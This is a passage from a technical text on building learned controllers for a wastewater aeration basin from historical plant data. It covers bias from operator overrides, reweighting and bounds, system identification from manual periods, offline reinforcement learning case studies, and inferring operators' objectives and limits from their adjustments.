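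No test on this log can reveal the error, because the log could be identical, row for row, if nobody had phoned and every high-load case carried a 30% risk. There would still be 15 breaches in 50 cases, but the overall risk of the low setpoint would be 10% instead of 16%.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes the same difficulty with judges, who probably rely on private information when they decide whom to release before trial. Ignoring that information produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations of the algorithm. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a single estimate is possible under two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded inputs. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case has some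 chance of being left alone. If people act on unrecorded information, the first assumption fails and the data support at best a range of estimates.

Confounding can also reverse the apparent effect of a control action. In override no. 318, the operator raised the oxygen setpoint because a dairy had phoned, and ammonia then rose anyway. A learner that receives only the measurements gets an example in which more oxygen precedes more ammonia, with nothing in the earlier readings to explain the rise. After enough such examples, it could learn that aeration is harmful.

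Such a model might still forecast ammonia well, because a sudden increase in oxygen does predict a load at this plant. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warned that a regression on happenstance data, his term for records that accumulate without a planned experiment, may be useful for prediction but "totally misleading" about causes. A controller's model has to get the causes right, because the controller changes the setpoint itself.

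### Why more of the same data does not help

A longer log reduces random error but not bias. With 850 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 8.2% runs from about 6.4% to 10.1%. With 85,000 cases, it would run from about 8.1% to 8.4%. The true value of 16% is outside both intervals, so the extra data would make the engineer more confident in a wrong estimate.

If operators override all 200 high-load cases, the log contains no example of a low setpoint under high load, however many years it covers. A learned model will still produce an estimate for those conditions, but it will be extrapolating from normal load.

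Ordinary automatic control causes a related problem, even without overrides. Shardt and Huang, in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification*, studied when engineers can work out a process's behaviour from routine operating data, meaning data from a loop whose setpoint never changes. A simple case shows how this can fail. Let y be the deviation of oxygen from its setpoint and u the deviation of the air valve from its usual position, and suppose the process follows

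y(next) = a·y + b·u + noise

The engineer wants b, the effect of the valve. If the controller is purely proportional, with u = −K·y, then substituting gives

y(next) = (a − bK)·y + noise

The data determine only a − bK. With K = 2, this value is 0.7 for a process with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and also for one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.05. The valve has twice the effect in the first process, but no amount of routine data can distinguish the two.

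This complete failure requires a proportional controller and no extra time delay, and most real loops are more complicated. But Shardt and Huang also simulated a controller with an integral term, using 10,000 data points. The estimates got worse as the process approached a parameter value at which identification is theoretically impossible.

Time in manual can be more informative here, because it breaks the fixed link between measurement and valve. *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification in the Age of Big Data* (Shardt, Yang and colleagues, 2020) suggests a minimum of 20 data points for a stretch of data without feedback control, against about 100 for routine operation. But the operator has to move the valve for the data to be informative, and if they open it whenever a tanker arrives, the effects of the air and the load are again mixed up.

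The basin's engineers need data on low setpoints that run under high load for reasons unrelated to the danger. Even a few dozen such cases would be more useful for estimating that risk than another year of the existing log.

### How treatment hides risk in medical records

Medical researchers met this problem when they trained models to predict which patients would deteriorate. A high-risk patient who gets prompt treatment may never deteriorate. If doctors consistently treat such patients, the model learns that their symptoms indicate low risk. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, call this treatment-related censoring and cite work by Paxton and colleagues from 2013. They were concerned that doctors who relied on the score would withhold treatment from the patients who most needed it.

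They demonstrated the effect with an invented disease, SyntheticFlu. Half the simulated patients tend to develop a rising temperature and the other half a rising white blood cell count, each on a ten-step scale. A patient who reaches step 10 dies. Between steps 6 and 9, a patient may receive treatment, which returns them to a harmless state. They trained a standard logistic regression on 1,000 patients to predict death within ten time steps and tested it on another 1,000.

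The model's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives; 0.5 is no better than chance. With no treatment in either group, the AUC was 0.974. It fell to 0.769 when patients with severe temperatures in the training group had a 30% chance of treatment at each step and nobody in the test group was treated. In the hardest test, doctors treated only high temperatures in the training group and only high cell counts in the test group, and the AUC was 0.510.

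When 10% of high temperatures were treated in both groups, however, the model scored 0.978. A test on held-out data from the same hospital would therefore not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a plant model can pass every test on last year's log and fail as soon as operators change when they intervene.

Dyagilev and Saria trained instead on comparisons of which of two patient states is more severe, rather than on deaths. The resulting scores had an AUC of at least 0.973 in every SyntheticFlu test. That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers generated the comparisons from a rule that matched how the simulated disease worked. Operators of the basin could compare pairs of past situations in the same way, but they would sometimes disagree or be wrong.

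The problem is common in medical data. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, notes that researchers often build models of untreated risk from groups that include treated people. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found large distortions in hospital records. Among pneumonia patients, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds, probably because these patients received more aggressive care.

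Lengerich and colleagues' intensive care data show a similar pattern for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney trouble. The risk of death peaked at moderately high levels, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and fell sharply at severe levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. An accurate model of these records would rank some of the sickest patients as relatively safe. They caution that confirming the cause would require prospective studies.

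Selection can also make an intervention look too good. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a comparison of surgery and radiation in which healthier patients were more likely to get surgery, so surgery looked like the better treatment although survival was similar. Operators on the basin instead give extra air to the worst cases, so their intervention looks worse than it is.

Overriding the basin's controller is more like treating a patient than like the bail decisions in much of the research on missing outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detaining a defendant before trial removes the outcome that the risk model is supposed to predict. The basin, however, still produces ammonia readings during an override, just as a treated patient still produces test results. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats missing outcomes and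 outcomes changed by the decision itself as separate problems. An engineer who counts an override without a breach as evidence that the situation was safe overlooks the second problem, because the override may have prevented the breach.

This problem is easier to handle in a plant than in medicine, for several reasons. Doctors can't withhold treatment from their sickest patients to see who would die, but a plant can sometimes deliberately run a low setpoint under high load, if ammonia starts well below the limit and an operator is ready to step in. A good plant log also contains the rejected proposal, whereas a medical record may omit a treatment the doctor considered and rejected. And the chemistry of a basin is simple enough that an engineer should distrust any model in which more oxygen produces more ammonia.

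The plant's main disadvantage is having few independent cases. Lengerich and colleagues' largest dataset covered 76,540 hospital stays, while the basin's 200 high-load cases might come from only 20 storms, with ten similar proposals in each. If so, they would contain much less information than 200 separate patients, and the confidence intervals above would be too narrow.

### Finding the faults in a historian

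Before looking for any of the three faults, an engineer should split the historian's data by controller mode, as Shardt and colleagues recommend, and check that the readings are real measurements. They used two months of data from a zinc plant at Mount Isa in Australia, where the zinc concentration at one point read −10,000%. They took this to mean that the process had stopped. A program that counts ammonia breaches on the basin would treat a reading of −10,000 as under the limit. The Mount Isa data also contained values that the historian had interpolated to align the signals. Interpolation can make an operator's sudden setpoint change look like a gradual ramp.

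Censoring is the easiest fault to find if the log includes the controller's proposed setpoints. An engineer can count the steps at which the proposed and executed setpoints differ for each range of load. The counts show how many outcomes are missing and at which loads, but the missing outcomes cannot be recovered.

Breaches can also be attributed to the wrong setpoint. If the controller's low oxygen setpoint has let ammonia build up for an hour, ammonia may exceed its limit shortly after the operator raises the setpoint. In a simple count, that breach will then be counted against the operator's setpoint. Breaches that cluster in the first hour or two of overrides suggest this error.

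To check for selection bias, the engineer compares overridden and untouched cases on conditions such as load, ammonia, temperature, hour and day of the week. The bias would be obvious in the invented example, where operators overrode 75% of high-load cases and no normal ones. A load range with no untouched cases is a more serious problem, because there is nothing to compare its overrides with.

Lengerich and colleagues offer two further signs in a plot of risk against a single measurement: a sudden jump at a round number, and a risk that rises and then falls as conditions get worse. Suppose breaches on the basin become more frequent as incoming ammonia rises to 30 mg/L, then suddenly become rarer above that level. The likely reason is that operators raise the oxygen at 30. The engineer can check by plotting the share of time under override against incoming ammonia, much as Lengerich and colleagues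 compared risk with recorded treatments. Sparse data can also produce a jump, so the risk plot needs confidence intervals.

Operators also distort the record when they always adjust several inputs together. If the basin's operators always raise the oxygen and the sludge return flow at the same moment, the log can't show which change lowered the ammonia. At Mount Isa, six of the ten inputs that Shardt and colleagues examined were almost perfectly correlated. Using all ten, they found few if any stretches of data informative enough to fit a model. They got better results with three inputs that were less closely related.

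When a confounding factor is not in the log, there are only indirect signs of it. One is an override that begins while every signal is normal, shortly before a disturbance, as with the dairy. Another is a model in which a control action has the opposite effect from the one that chemistry predicts. A third is a jump in prediction errors when a new crew starts on the same equipment, since the crews may be acting on different information.

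Automatic methods can flag some of these periods. Shardt and Huang's method divides a record wherever the relation between input and output changes. In a test on a heated tank, it found the periods between three deliberate changes, with some delay. But it can't identify the cause of a change, because an unmeasured load, a failing sensor and a worn valve may all look alike.

Operators' comments sometimes give the missing cause. Stanford HAI reports on researchers who searched the free text of medical records for words that predicted both the treatment and the outcome. In the basin's records, "dairy" would probably be such a word. But if nobody wrote down the phone call, the overrides may look random, and the engineer can't tell from the log whether they were harmless practice or responses to a danger only the operators knew about. The engineer can find out by asking the operators while they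 still remember.

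## Selecting and correcting plant data before training

An engineer preparing the basin's log for training can drop each overridden stretch, keep it labeled with the executed action, cut the episode at the takeover, or give extra weight to similar cases that operators left alone. An episode is a run of consecutive steps that the learner treats as one trial. None of these options suits every override, and each introduces its own error.

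### Storing the right action

Whichever option the engineer picks, storing the proposed action with the outcome of the operator's action corrupts the data. In the example of 1,000 low-setpoint proposals, operators replaced 150 of the 200 high-load proposals with a high setpoint, and 15 of those 150 cases ended in a breach. If the training data label all 200 cases as "low", the low setpoint appears to cause 45 breaches, a rate of 22.5%, when the true rate is 60%. The error grows the more of these proposals operators replace. If they had replaced all 200, with the same 10% breach rate, the low setpoint would look as safe as the high one.

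The same error affects the value function. When the controller proposes 1.1 mg/L and the basin gets 2.2, the reward includes the blower energy for 2.2, and the next state reflects the extra oxygen. An update to Q(s, 1.1) from that step moves it towards the value of 2.2, so the low setpoint appears to use more energy and carry less ammonia risk than it really does. Since Q for each step depends on the estimated value of the next, the error also spreads to the steps before the override.

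The problem gets worse if the software calculates energy use from the proposed setpoint instead of the metered power. The low setpoint then appears to be safe and to use little energy. The controller will propose it more often, operators will override it more often, and every override will add another false example.

### Keeping, dropping and cutting

For an off-policy method that learns from single steps, the best default is usually to keep the overridden stretch and label it with the action that was executed. The 150 overridden cases then provide good evidence about the high setpoint under high load, but still no evidence about the low one. The same rule applies to clamped actions and to the ramp after a return of control.

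This only works if the recorded state includes whatever made the operator act. If it doesn't, as with the dairy's phone call, the learner gets examples in which extra oxygen seems to raise ammonia. The executed action must also be one the learner could have chosen, so data from hours when the operator held the air valve by hand can't be used to train a value function over setpoints.

The engineer should drop data when the measurements are wrong or the plant was in a condition that won't recur, such as a blower being out for repair. If an oxygen probe was bad, that means removing all data recorded since the probe last agreed with a reliable reading. Dropping ordinary overrides discards evidence about the operator's setpoint, and if load isn't one of the model's inputs, the misleading 8.2% remains.

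Deleting rows can create false data. Suppose a script removes the rows of override no. 318, from 14:05 until the return of control at 17:35, and then pairs each remaining row with the next. The 14:00 row is then paired with the 17:35 row, so oxygen appears to have doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 mg/L in five minutes under a low setpoint.

Cutting the episode at the takeover and starting a new one at the return prevents such false joins and suits methods that learn from whole sequences. But the learner must not treat the cut as a true end, because the basin kept running. When an episode truly ends, there is no next state, and the target for Q is just the last reward. Suppose each step carries a penalty of one unit and γ is 0.99. Continuing indefinitely then has a discounted penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units. A learner that treats a takeover as a true end leaves out this penalty, and would learn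 that provoking an operator is worth 100 units. The target should instead include the estimated value of the state at takeover.

Cutting also hides delayed harm. Luo and colleagues trained BCOOLER, the building-cooling controller, by labelling each action with the average power use over a fixed period afterwards and the highest or lowest value of each constrained measurement in that period. With a three-hour period on the basin, the label for every action in the three hours before a takeover would include some of the effect of the operator's aeration. Ending the period at the takeover removes that effect, but it also removes the ammonia that the low setpoint was about to cause, so the training data would lack the penalty in the cases where an operator foresaw the harm.

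### Weighting the cases that operators left alone

Reweighting tries to repair the selection bias instead of removing rows. In inverse-probability weighting, each untouched case stands in for the overridden cases that resembled it. If e(X) is the probability that operators leave a case with recorded conditions X alone, the estimated risk of the low setpoint across N proposals is

risk = (1/N) · Σ Y/e(X)

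where the sum runs over the untouched cases and Y is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. Operators left 50 of the 200 high-load cases alone, so e is 0.25 and each of those cases gets a weight of four. They left every normal-load case alone, so those keep a weight of one. The 30 high-load breaches count as 120, the 40 normal ones stay at 40, and the estimate is 160 in 1,000, the correct 16%.

| Treatment of the 150 overridden cases | Low-setpoint risk, high load | Low-setpoint risk, all cases |
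|---|---|---|
| True value | 60% | 16% |
| Stored under the proposed action | 22.5% | 8.5% |
| Dropped, no weights | 60% | 8.2% |
| Dropped, untouched high-load cases weighted by four | 60% | 16% |
| The same weights, but operators also acted on unrecorded phone calls | 30% | 10% |

In training, the same weights multiply each case's error, so that the model fits the rare high-load cases more closely. The weights make little difference if load is already an input and the model is flexible enough to learn a separate risk for high load. They matter more when the model is simple or the engineer wants a single figure for the whole plant.

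The weights are correct only if the log records every cause that affected both the operator's decision and the outcome, and if the probability of an override is below one in every condition. Any single estimate from such a log relies on the same two assumptions. The first fails in the last row of the table, where the 50 high-load cases without an override were the safer ones, so multiplying them by four increases the error.

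Even when the probability of an override is only close to one, the estimate can depend heavily on a few untouched cases. With 50 untouched high-load cases, adding or removing one breach changes the overall estimate by 0.4 percentage points. With five, each would need a weight of 40, and a single breach would change the estimate by four points. The engineer should therefore check the largest weights before trusting the result.

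If operators had overridden all 200 high-load cases, no weighting could recover the low setpoint's risk, but the log would still set limits on it. The 40 normal-load breaches are certain, and the low setpoint might have caused anywhere from 0 to 200 breaches under high load. Its overall risk is then between 40 and 240 in 1,000, or 4% to 24%.

We can narrow that range by assuming, based on chemistry, that less air does not make a breach less likely under the same load. If the high setpoint breached the limit in 10% of the 200 cases, the low one would have breached it in at least 20 of them, which raises the lower bound to 6%. If the utility accepts a risk of at most 5%, that would be enough to reject unattended running, even though the exact risk is unknown.

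Bounds are also useful when the engineer suspects missing causes. If nobody acted on phone calls, the log with the original 150 overrides contains 70 breaches in untouched cases, so the risk lies between 7% and 22% whatever the operators' reasons were. In the version with phone calls, the log contains 55 such breaches, and the risk lies between 5.5% and 20.5%. Both ranges include the true risk of 16%.

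Weighting is much harder for a whole policy than for a single decision. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, the engineer multiplies each recorded episode's total reward by

π(a₀|s₀)/β(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × …

where π is the new policy's probability of each recorded action and β is the behaviour policy's. Even a ratio of 1.1 at every five-minute step grows to about 31 over three hours, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Bloor and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle. Most industrial controllers are deterministic, so a new one that disagrees with the recorded action gives that action a probability of zero, and the episode drops out of the estimate. Old records also describe equipment that may since have worn. The survey concludes that such estimates need further work before process plants can rely on them.

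### When hours in manual are the best data

Some takeovers give the learner evidence that normal operation can't. Routine data from a proportional controller could not distinguish a process with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 from one with a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, but an operator can tell them apart by moving the valve by hand and waiting for oxygen to settle. After a one-unit step, oxygen settles b/(1 − a) units above its starting point, which is 1.0 for the first process and 0.25 for the second.

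Useful moves of this kind are scattered through years of records, and finding them by eye would take too long. One algorithm searches for them by treating manual and automatic periods separately. In manual, it looks for changes in the valve position. In automatic, it looks for changes in the setpoint, and it ignores periods with a constant setpoint because its developers found that they very rarely produce useful models. It works through a loop's record in five steps:

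1. Split the record wherever the mode changes, and discard pieces that are too short.
2. Check whether the valve (in manual) or the setpoint (in automatic) moved.
3. Check whether the measurement then varied by more than a set amount, for example 1% of its range.
4. Fit a flexible linear model that can absorb an unknown time delay, and check whether the data determine its coefficients or leave many combinations almost equally good.
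5. Test whether past valve positions improve the prediction of the measurement beyond what its own past values can do. Keep the interval only if they do, and use the strength of the result to rank it.

The last test catches a common false alarm. In one temperature loop in manual mode, an outside disturbance changed the temperature a lot while the valve hardly moved. The interval passed the earlier checks, but the algorithm rejected it because past valve positions didn't help predict the temperature.

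Its developers ran it on 37 months of data from a chemical plant with 195 control loops, about 1.15 billion samples. The search took 168 minutes on a desktop computer and kept about 1.45% of the data. The plant's engineers had sometimes put loops in manual and stepped the valves to build models. The algorithm found all of these known experiments, along with many other intervals. Models built from the selected data were very similar to the ones the engineers had obtained.

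That is strong evidence that it can find good experiments, but weaker evidence about ordinary overrides. If an operator opens the valve whenever a tanker arrives, for example, valve positions help predict oxygen and the interval would pass the fifth test. An engineer therefore still has to check why the operator opened it.

The method also gets harder to use with several inputs. In *Automated System Identification in Mineral Processing Industries*, Shardt and Brooks applied a version of it to 31 days of data from the zinc plant at Mount Isa. Correlated inputs again prevented them from using all the measurements together. Smaller sets of inputs gave usable intervals, but the resulting models explained only 13% to 38% of the variation in zinc concentration. They considered these models good enough as rough starting models for further plant tests. They also assumed that the process was under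 control throughout the month, so the data may contain unmarked hours in manual control.

### Why BCOOLER trained on its own data

Hours under a fallback controller raise the opposite problem, because there are many of them but they may contain almost no variation. BCOOLER's team had less than a year of records from the building's rule-based controller, which had no randomness and kept many settings constant throughout. Networks trained on these data often predicted energy use only from conditions such as weather and load, without using the settings.

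The networks predicted the recorded data well even though they ignored the settings, because a setting that never changes can't explain any variation. But BCOOLER chose its actions by comparing the predicted results of different settings, and a network that ignores settings can't rank them. Measuring prediction error on the recorded data therefore didn't reveal the fault.

Luo and colleagues tested how the model's predictions responded to each setting. In one test, they took a state in which the chillers were cooling water to 42°F and used the model to predict how energy use would change if that target moved half a degree up or down. They compared the prediction with what they expected from engineering knowledge and the plant's history. Splitting the network into parts, each with inputs chosen for the quantities it predicted, brought the predictions much closer to those expectations.

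The team also decided to train only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control. Those data covered far more combinations of settings than data from other periods, but they accumulated slowly, at around 300 samples a day. The trials were too short to measure how much this choice contributed to the energy savings. The two-hour exclusion after each handover was a separate rule that applied only to the energy comparison.

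The basin's fallback creates the same risk, since it holds oxygen at 2.0 mg/L all day. A model trained mostly on those days could forecast ammonia well from load and temperature without learning how the setpoint affects it. A simple test would be to compare the model's ammonia predictions at 0.8 and 2.0 mg/L with everything else equal. The lower setpoint slows the conversion of ammonia by about 23%, so a model that predicts no difference isn't fit to choose setpoints. Keeping only a sample of the fallback days, along with every period in which the setpoint varied, could correct this.

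### Learning from start-ups and grade changes run by hand

Operators often run start-ups and grade changes (switches from one product specification to another) by hand, so there is little automatic control to compare with. Each run has a clear beginning and end, so the learner can use its complete outcome without cutting the run.

Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, propose a method for learning from such records. It first trains a model, called a critic, to predict the total discounted reward that followed each recorded action. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each combination of state and action and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the combination is unlike anything in the record. At each step, the controller chooses the action a that maximises

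Q(s,a) − λ₁·(reconstruction error) − λ₂·(change from the previous action)²

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly it avoids unfamiliar actions and abrupt moves.

Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON only in simulation. Their "historical" records came from PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) with randomly chosen gains, not human operators. They simulated 100 runs of a polymerisation reactor start-up, each lasting 100 hours and together totalling 20,000 steps. Over 100 new simulated runs, HOFLON achieved an average total reward of 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the PI controllers and 10,583 for implicit Q-learning, an established method that avoids evaluating actions missing from the data.

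Another simulation covered a paper machine switching to a heavier grade, with 100 runs of 250 steps for training. HOFLON controlled ash and moisture more closely than the PI controllers did, but paper weight somewhat less closely.

The random gains probably make these records more informative than a real plant's. They produced fast, slow and oscillating start-ups from the same initial conditions, while a crew following one written procedure might produce 100 nearly identical ones. The reactor's critic also received concentrations inside the reactor, which many plants can't measure continuously.

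*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested HOFLON with and without the penalty for unfamiliar actions. It used data from the same 100 simulated reactor start-ups and counted a run as failed if its total reward was below 6,000. HOFLON completed all 15 test runs with the penalty, but failed in 4 of 15 without it.

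The penalty had this effect even though it was tiny. In one typical state, it varied by at most 0.024 reward units between actions, while the critic's predictions varied by 247. HOFLON's critic consists of decision trees, which give many actions exactly the same value, so even a very small penalty can determine which of them scores highest.

Chan and colleagues then replaced both models with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction μ with a standard deviation σ, which is small near recorded data and large far from them. Their controller maximises μ − κσ, with the same penalty on abrupt moves, so a larger κ makes it less likely to choose actions far from the recorded data.

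With κ = 0, 13 of 15 runs failed. In those runs, the controller raised the coolant to its limit of 400 K, and the simulated reactor overheated to more than 550 K. In the records, the coolant had always stayed between 340 and 344 K. With κ = 3, no run failed, the median reward was 13,464 and the reactor never exceeded 356 K.

The critic behind those failures had accurately predicted the rewards of recorded runs it had not trained on, with an R² of 0.978. As with BCOOLER, accurate predictions for recorded actions did not mean that the controller would choose good ones. The results for κ = 3 are less conclusive, because every run started from the same state in the same simulated reactor and only the measurement noise differed. Chan and colleagues had also chosen κ = 3 using the same noise sequences on which they reported the results, though with a different version of the Gaussian process.

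A penalty for unfamiliar actions has a drawback in the basin too. If operators have always raised the oxygen under high load, the controller will avoid low setpoints in those conditions because they are unfamiliar. That is prudent, but the controller will keep the operators' caution even where it was unnecessary, and it will never collect the data that could show where that was.

Researchers have also trained controllers on operators' records from real plants. Bloor and colleagues report that Park and colleagues trained a temperature controller on historical data from an industrial dividing-wall column, a distillation column with an internal wall that lets one vessel do the work of two, and then fine-tuned it on the live column. The learning method had to suit manual operation, in which people make adjustments in separate steps instead of over a continuous range. Operators of the basin might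 likewise enter 2.0, 2.2 or 2.5 mg/L but never 2.13, which would leave gaps in the training data.

In *Implementation of reinforcement learning for enhanced pressure control*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a pressure controller for an oil refinery's crude distillation unit on logs of several operators' manual control. When they trained a standard algorithm on the logs and deployed it directly, its value estimates were seriously wrong. They added a conservative term, which typically lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't support, and information about the total reward remaining in each recorded run.

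On the real unit, operators spent 84% less time intervening than under manual control, and the cumulative pressure error was 12.8% lower. Any controller that operators were willing to leave on would be expected to reduce their work greatly. The lower pressure error is therefore better evidence that the controller had learned to regulate pressure more closely than the operators whose logs it trained on.

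## Inferring operators' objectives and unstated limits from their adjustments

The reward for the aeration basin must include a price for ammonia. The electricity bill gives the cost of running the blowers, but no invoice shows what the utility would pay for 1 mg/L less ammonia in its effluent. Operators make that trade-off whenever they change a setpoint, so an engineer can try to infer the price from their choices and unwritten limits from the settings they avoid.

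Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision for a given objective and set of constraints. Inverse optimisation, as defined in *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), starts from the decisions and finds objectives, constraints or both that make them optimal or nearly so. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly looks for the reward that would explain a sequence of actions. An inferred objective, unlike a copy of the operator's setpoints, also applies in conditions where no operator has ever stepped in.

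### Bounding the price of ammonia

In an invented example, an operator raises the basin's oxygen setpoint from 1.5 to 2.0 mg/L. The change costs 20 euros a day in blower energy and cuts predicted ammonia by 0.4 mg/L. A further step would cost another 25 euros and cut ammonia by only 0.1 mg/L, and the operator declines it. If w is the value of a reduction, in euros per mg/L per day, the two choices give

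0.4w ≥ 20, so w ≥ 50

0.1w ≤ 25, so w ≤ 250

The operator therefore values a reduction in ammonia at 50 to 250 euros per mg/L per day. That range is wide, but it rules out a reward function that prices ammonia at 10 euros.

The bounds depend on what the operator believed, which may differ from the model's prediction. An operator who expected the first step to cut ammonia by only 0.2 mg/L must value a reduction at 100 euros or more. The upper bound also assumes that the operator considered the further step. Someone who always enters 2.0 out of habit hasn't rejected that step, so the upper bound of 250 has no basis. The price probably isn't constant, since 1 mg/L matters much more just below the legal limit than far below it, so an engineer should estimate it separately for each range of ammonia.

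### Choices that no single price explains

More choices can narrow the range, but they can also contradict each other. Suppose an operator on the day shift pays 30 euros for a cut of 0.2 mg/L, which implies a price of at least 150 euros per mg/L. A week later, an operator on the night shift declines the same cut at 24 euros, which implies a price of at most 120, so no single price fits both choices.

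Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, handle such conflicts by measuring how far each decision falls short of the best alternative. Their method chooses the cost weights c that

minimise Σ εᵢ + λ‖c‖₁

subject to cᵀxᵢ − cᵀx̃ ≤ εᵢ for every alternative x̃ available in case i

Here xᵢ is the recorded decision, described by quantities such as energy use and ammonia. The shortfall εᵢ, which can't be negative, is the extra cost of that decision compared with the best alternative. The λ term pushes unimportant weights towards zero. The engineer also has to rule out setting every weight to zero, because all decisions would then look equally good. For the basin, the engineer can do this by fixing the energy price at its real value.

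With all four choices and no λ term, the total shortfall is 10 euros a day at w = 100 and 16 at w = 200. It is lowest, at 6 euros, for any w between 120 and 150. The method would return that range, although no price in it explains both the day shift's choice and the night shift's.

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to a plant owned by the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order, and planners decide how long to make each one before switching. After interviewing a planner, the researchers drew up seven possible objectives, including low storage costs, stock levels within set ranges, regular production cycles and few gaps in production. They repeatedly fitted the weights of these objectives to 50 of 70 past plans and tested the result on the other 20.

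The fitted weight on storage cost was zero, although storage cost was the only objective with a known price. A model that minimised storage cost alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. Planners cared far more about running short than about having too much. An aeration controller that minimises energy because only energy has a price could misrepresent its operators' priorities in the same way.

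The researchers then turned the weights into 11 statements about how planners think and showed them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two. One rejected statement was that planners weigh idle time against stock levels; the expert explained that they almost never idle the plant on purpose. Some of the plans contained short gaps that nobody could explain, and the model could reproduce them only by giving downtime too little weight. Similarly, a blower failure that holds oxygen in the basin at 0.9 mg/L for a day would look like the choice of an operator who doesn't mind ammonia.

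The other rejected statement was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. That ranking reversed when the model allowed the weights to change over the planning period, so it depended on the form of the model.

Nine out of eleven is encouraging, but some of the confirmed statements, such as a strong desire to reduce downtime, would be true of almost any plant. The study also treated several planners as one decision-maker. And planning is easier to interpret than live control, because planners have time to compare alternatives that an operator facing an alarm may lack.

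### Allowing for mistakes

Inequalities treat every choice as deliberate. A softer model assumes that operators usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones:

P(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′))

The sum runs over all the options a′ the operator had. Q is the value function, and β measures how reliably the operator picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that as β grows, the operator almost always picks the best option and the formula turns back into inequalities.

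In the first example, the operator had three options: stay at 1.5, go to 2.0, or take the further step as well. Their values in euros a day are 0, 0.4w − 20 and 0.5w − 45. With β at 0.1 per euro, the probability of choosing 2.0 depends on w as follows.

| Value of a reduction, w (euros per mg/L per day) | Probability of choosing 2.0 mg/L |
|---|---|
| 30 | 30% |
| 50 | 47% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 150 | 72% |
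| 250 | 50% |
| 300 | 38% |

The inequalities exclude a value of 30, but here it is only less likely, because the operator might have made a mistake. Ten independent choices of the same kind would favour 100 over 30 by a factor of about 8,000. They would still barely distinguish 100 from 150, because that requires choices at different prices. If one operator enters 2.0 ten times out of habit, the choices are not independent, and the factor would exaggerate the evidence.

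An engineer also has to estimate β, and a low estimate can be misleading. If an operator raises oxygen after phone calls from the dairy and the data doesn't include the calls, the operator's choices look erratic. The model would then give those choices less weight, although they were based on better information than the data contains.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to many kinds of human behaviour by identifying the options the person was choosing between. When someone switches a robot off, the options are what the robot was about to do and standing still. On the basin, switching off the learned controller means running at the fallback's 2.0 mg/L, so the switch-off is evidence that the operator preferred a steady 2.0 mg/L to whatever they expected the controller to do next.

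The operator's choice of intervention is also informative. An operator who switches the controller off could have entered a new setpoint instead, so they may object to more than the current proposal. Jeon and colleagues warn that an engineer who is wrong about which options the operator had may infer the wrong reward. For example, if the control screen accepts only steps of 0.5 mg/L, an operator who wanted 1.8 will enter 2.0 and appear to care more about ammonia than they do.

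### Corrections with side effects

Research on learning from corrections began mostly with robot arms, where a person pushes the arm to change its path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, which extends papers that Bajcsy led in 2017 and 2018, treat each push as evidence about what the person wants. The robot describes a path by features, such as a cup's height above the table, and gives each feature a weight. After a push, it updates the weights θ:

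θ_new = θ_old + α·[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)]

Φ adds up each feature along the path, and α sets the size of the update. If the corrected path keeps the cup lower, the robot raises the weight on keeping it low and replans the rest of its movement.

A person who pushes a robot to correct it usually changes more features of its motion than they intended. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to accidentally pull it towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature's weight, and 3.56 when it updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most. When the simulated person made no errors, the two rules worked equally well.

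They also tested the method on a real robot arm with ten participants. Participants used less effort when the arm learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original plan after each push. But the researchers had shown them which path to teach, so the experiment did not test whether the method can discover a person's own preferences.

In the basin, side effects are unavoidable because more air always uses more energy. When an operator raises the setpoint from 1.1 to 2.2, updating every weight would make low ammonia more important and saving energy less important. Updating only the weight for whatever changed most could be worse. If energy use changed more than ammonia, the controller would learn that the operator prefers to use more electricity. The engineer should keep the energy weight fixed and adjust only the ammonia weight, and only after several overrides. Unlike the robot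 arm, which has to learn within seconds, the basin's controller can wait until someone has checked that a faulty probe didn't prompt the change.

### Limits inferred from what operators never do

Some behaviour is easier to explain with a limit than with a price. If operators never run the basin below 1.2 mg/L, they may dislike low oxygen, or they may know of a reason why it must not happen. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the forbidden region that best explains the gap. For a recorded run ξ with total reward R(ξ), they assume

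P(ξ|C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ respects the limits C, and 0 otherwise

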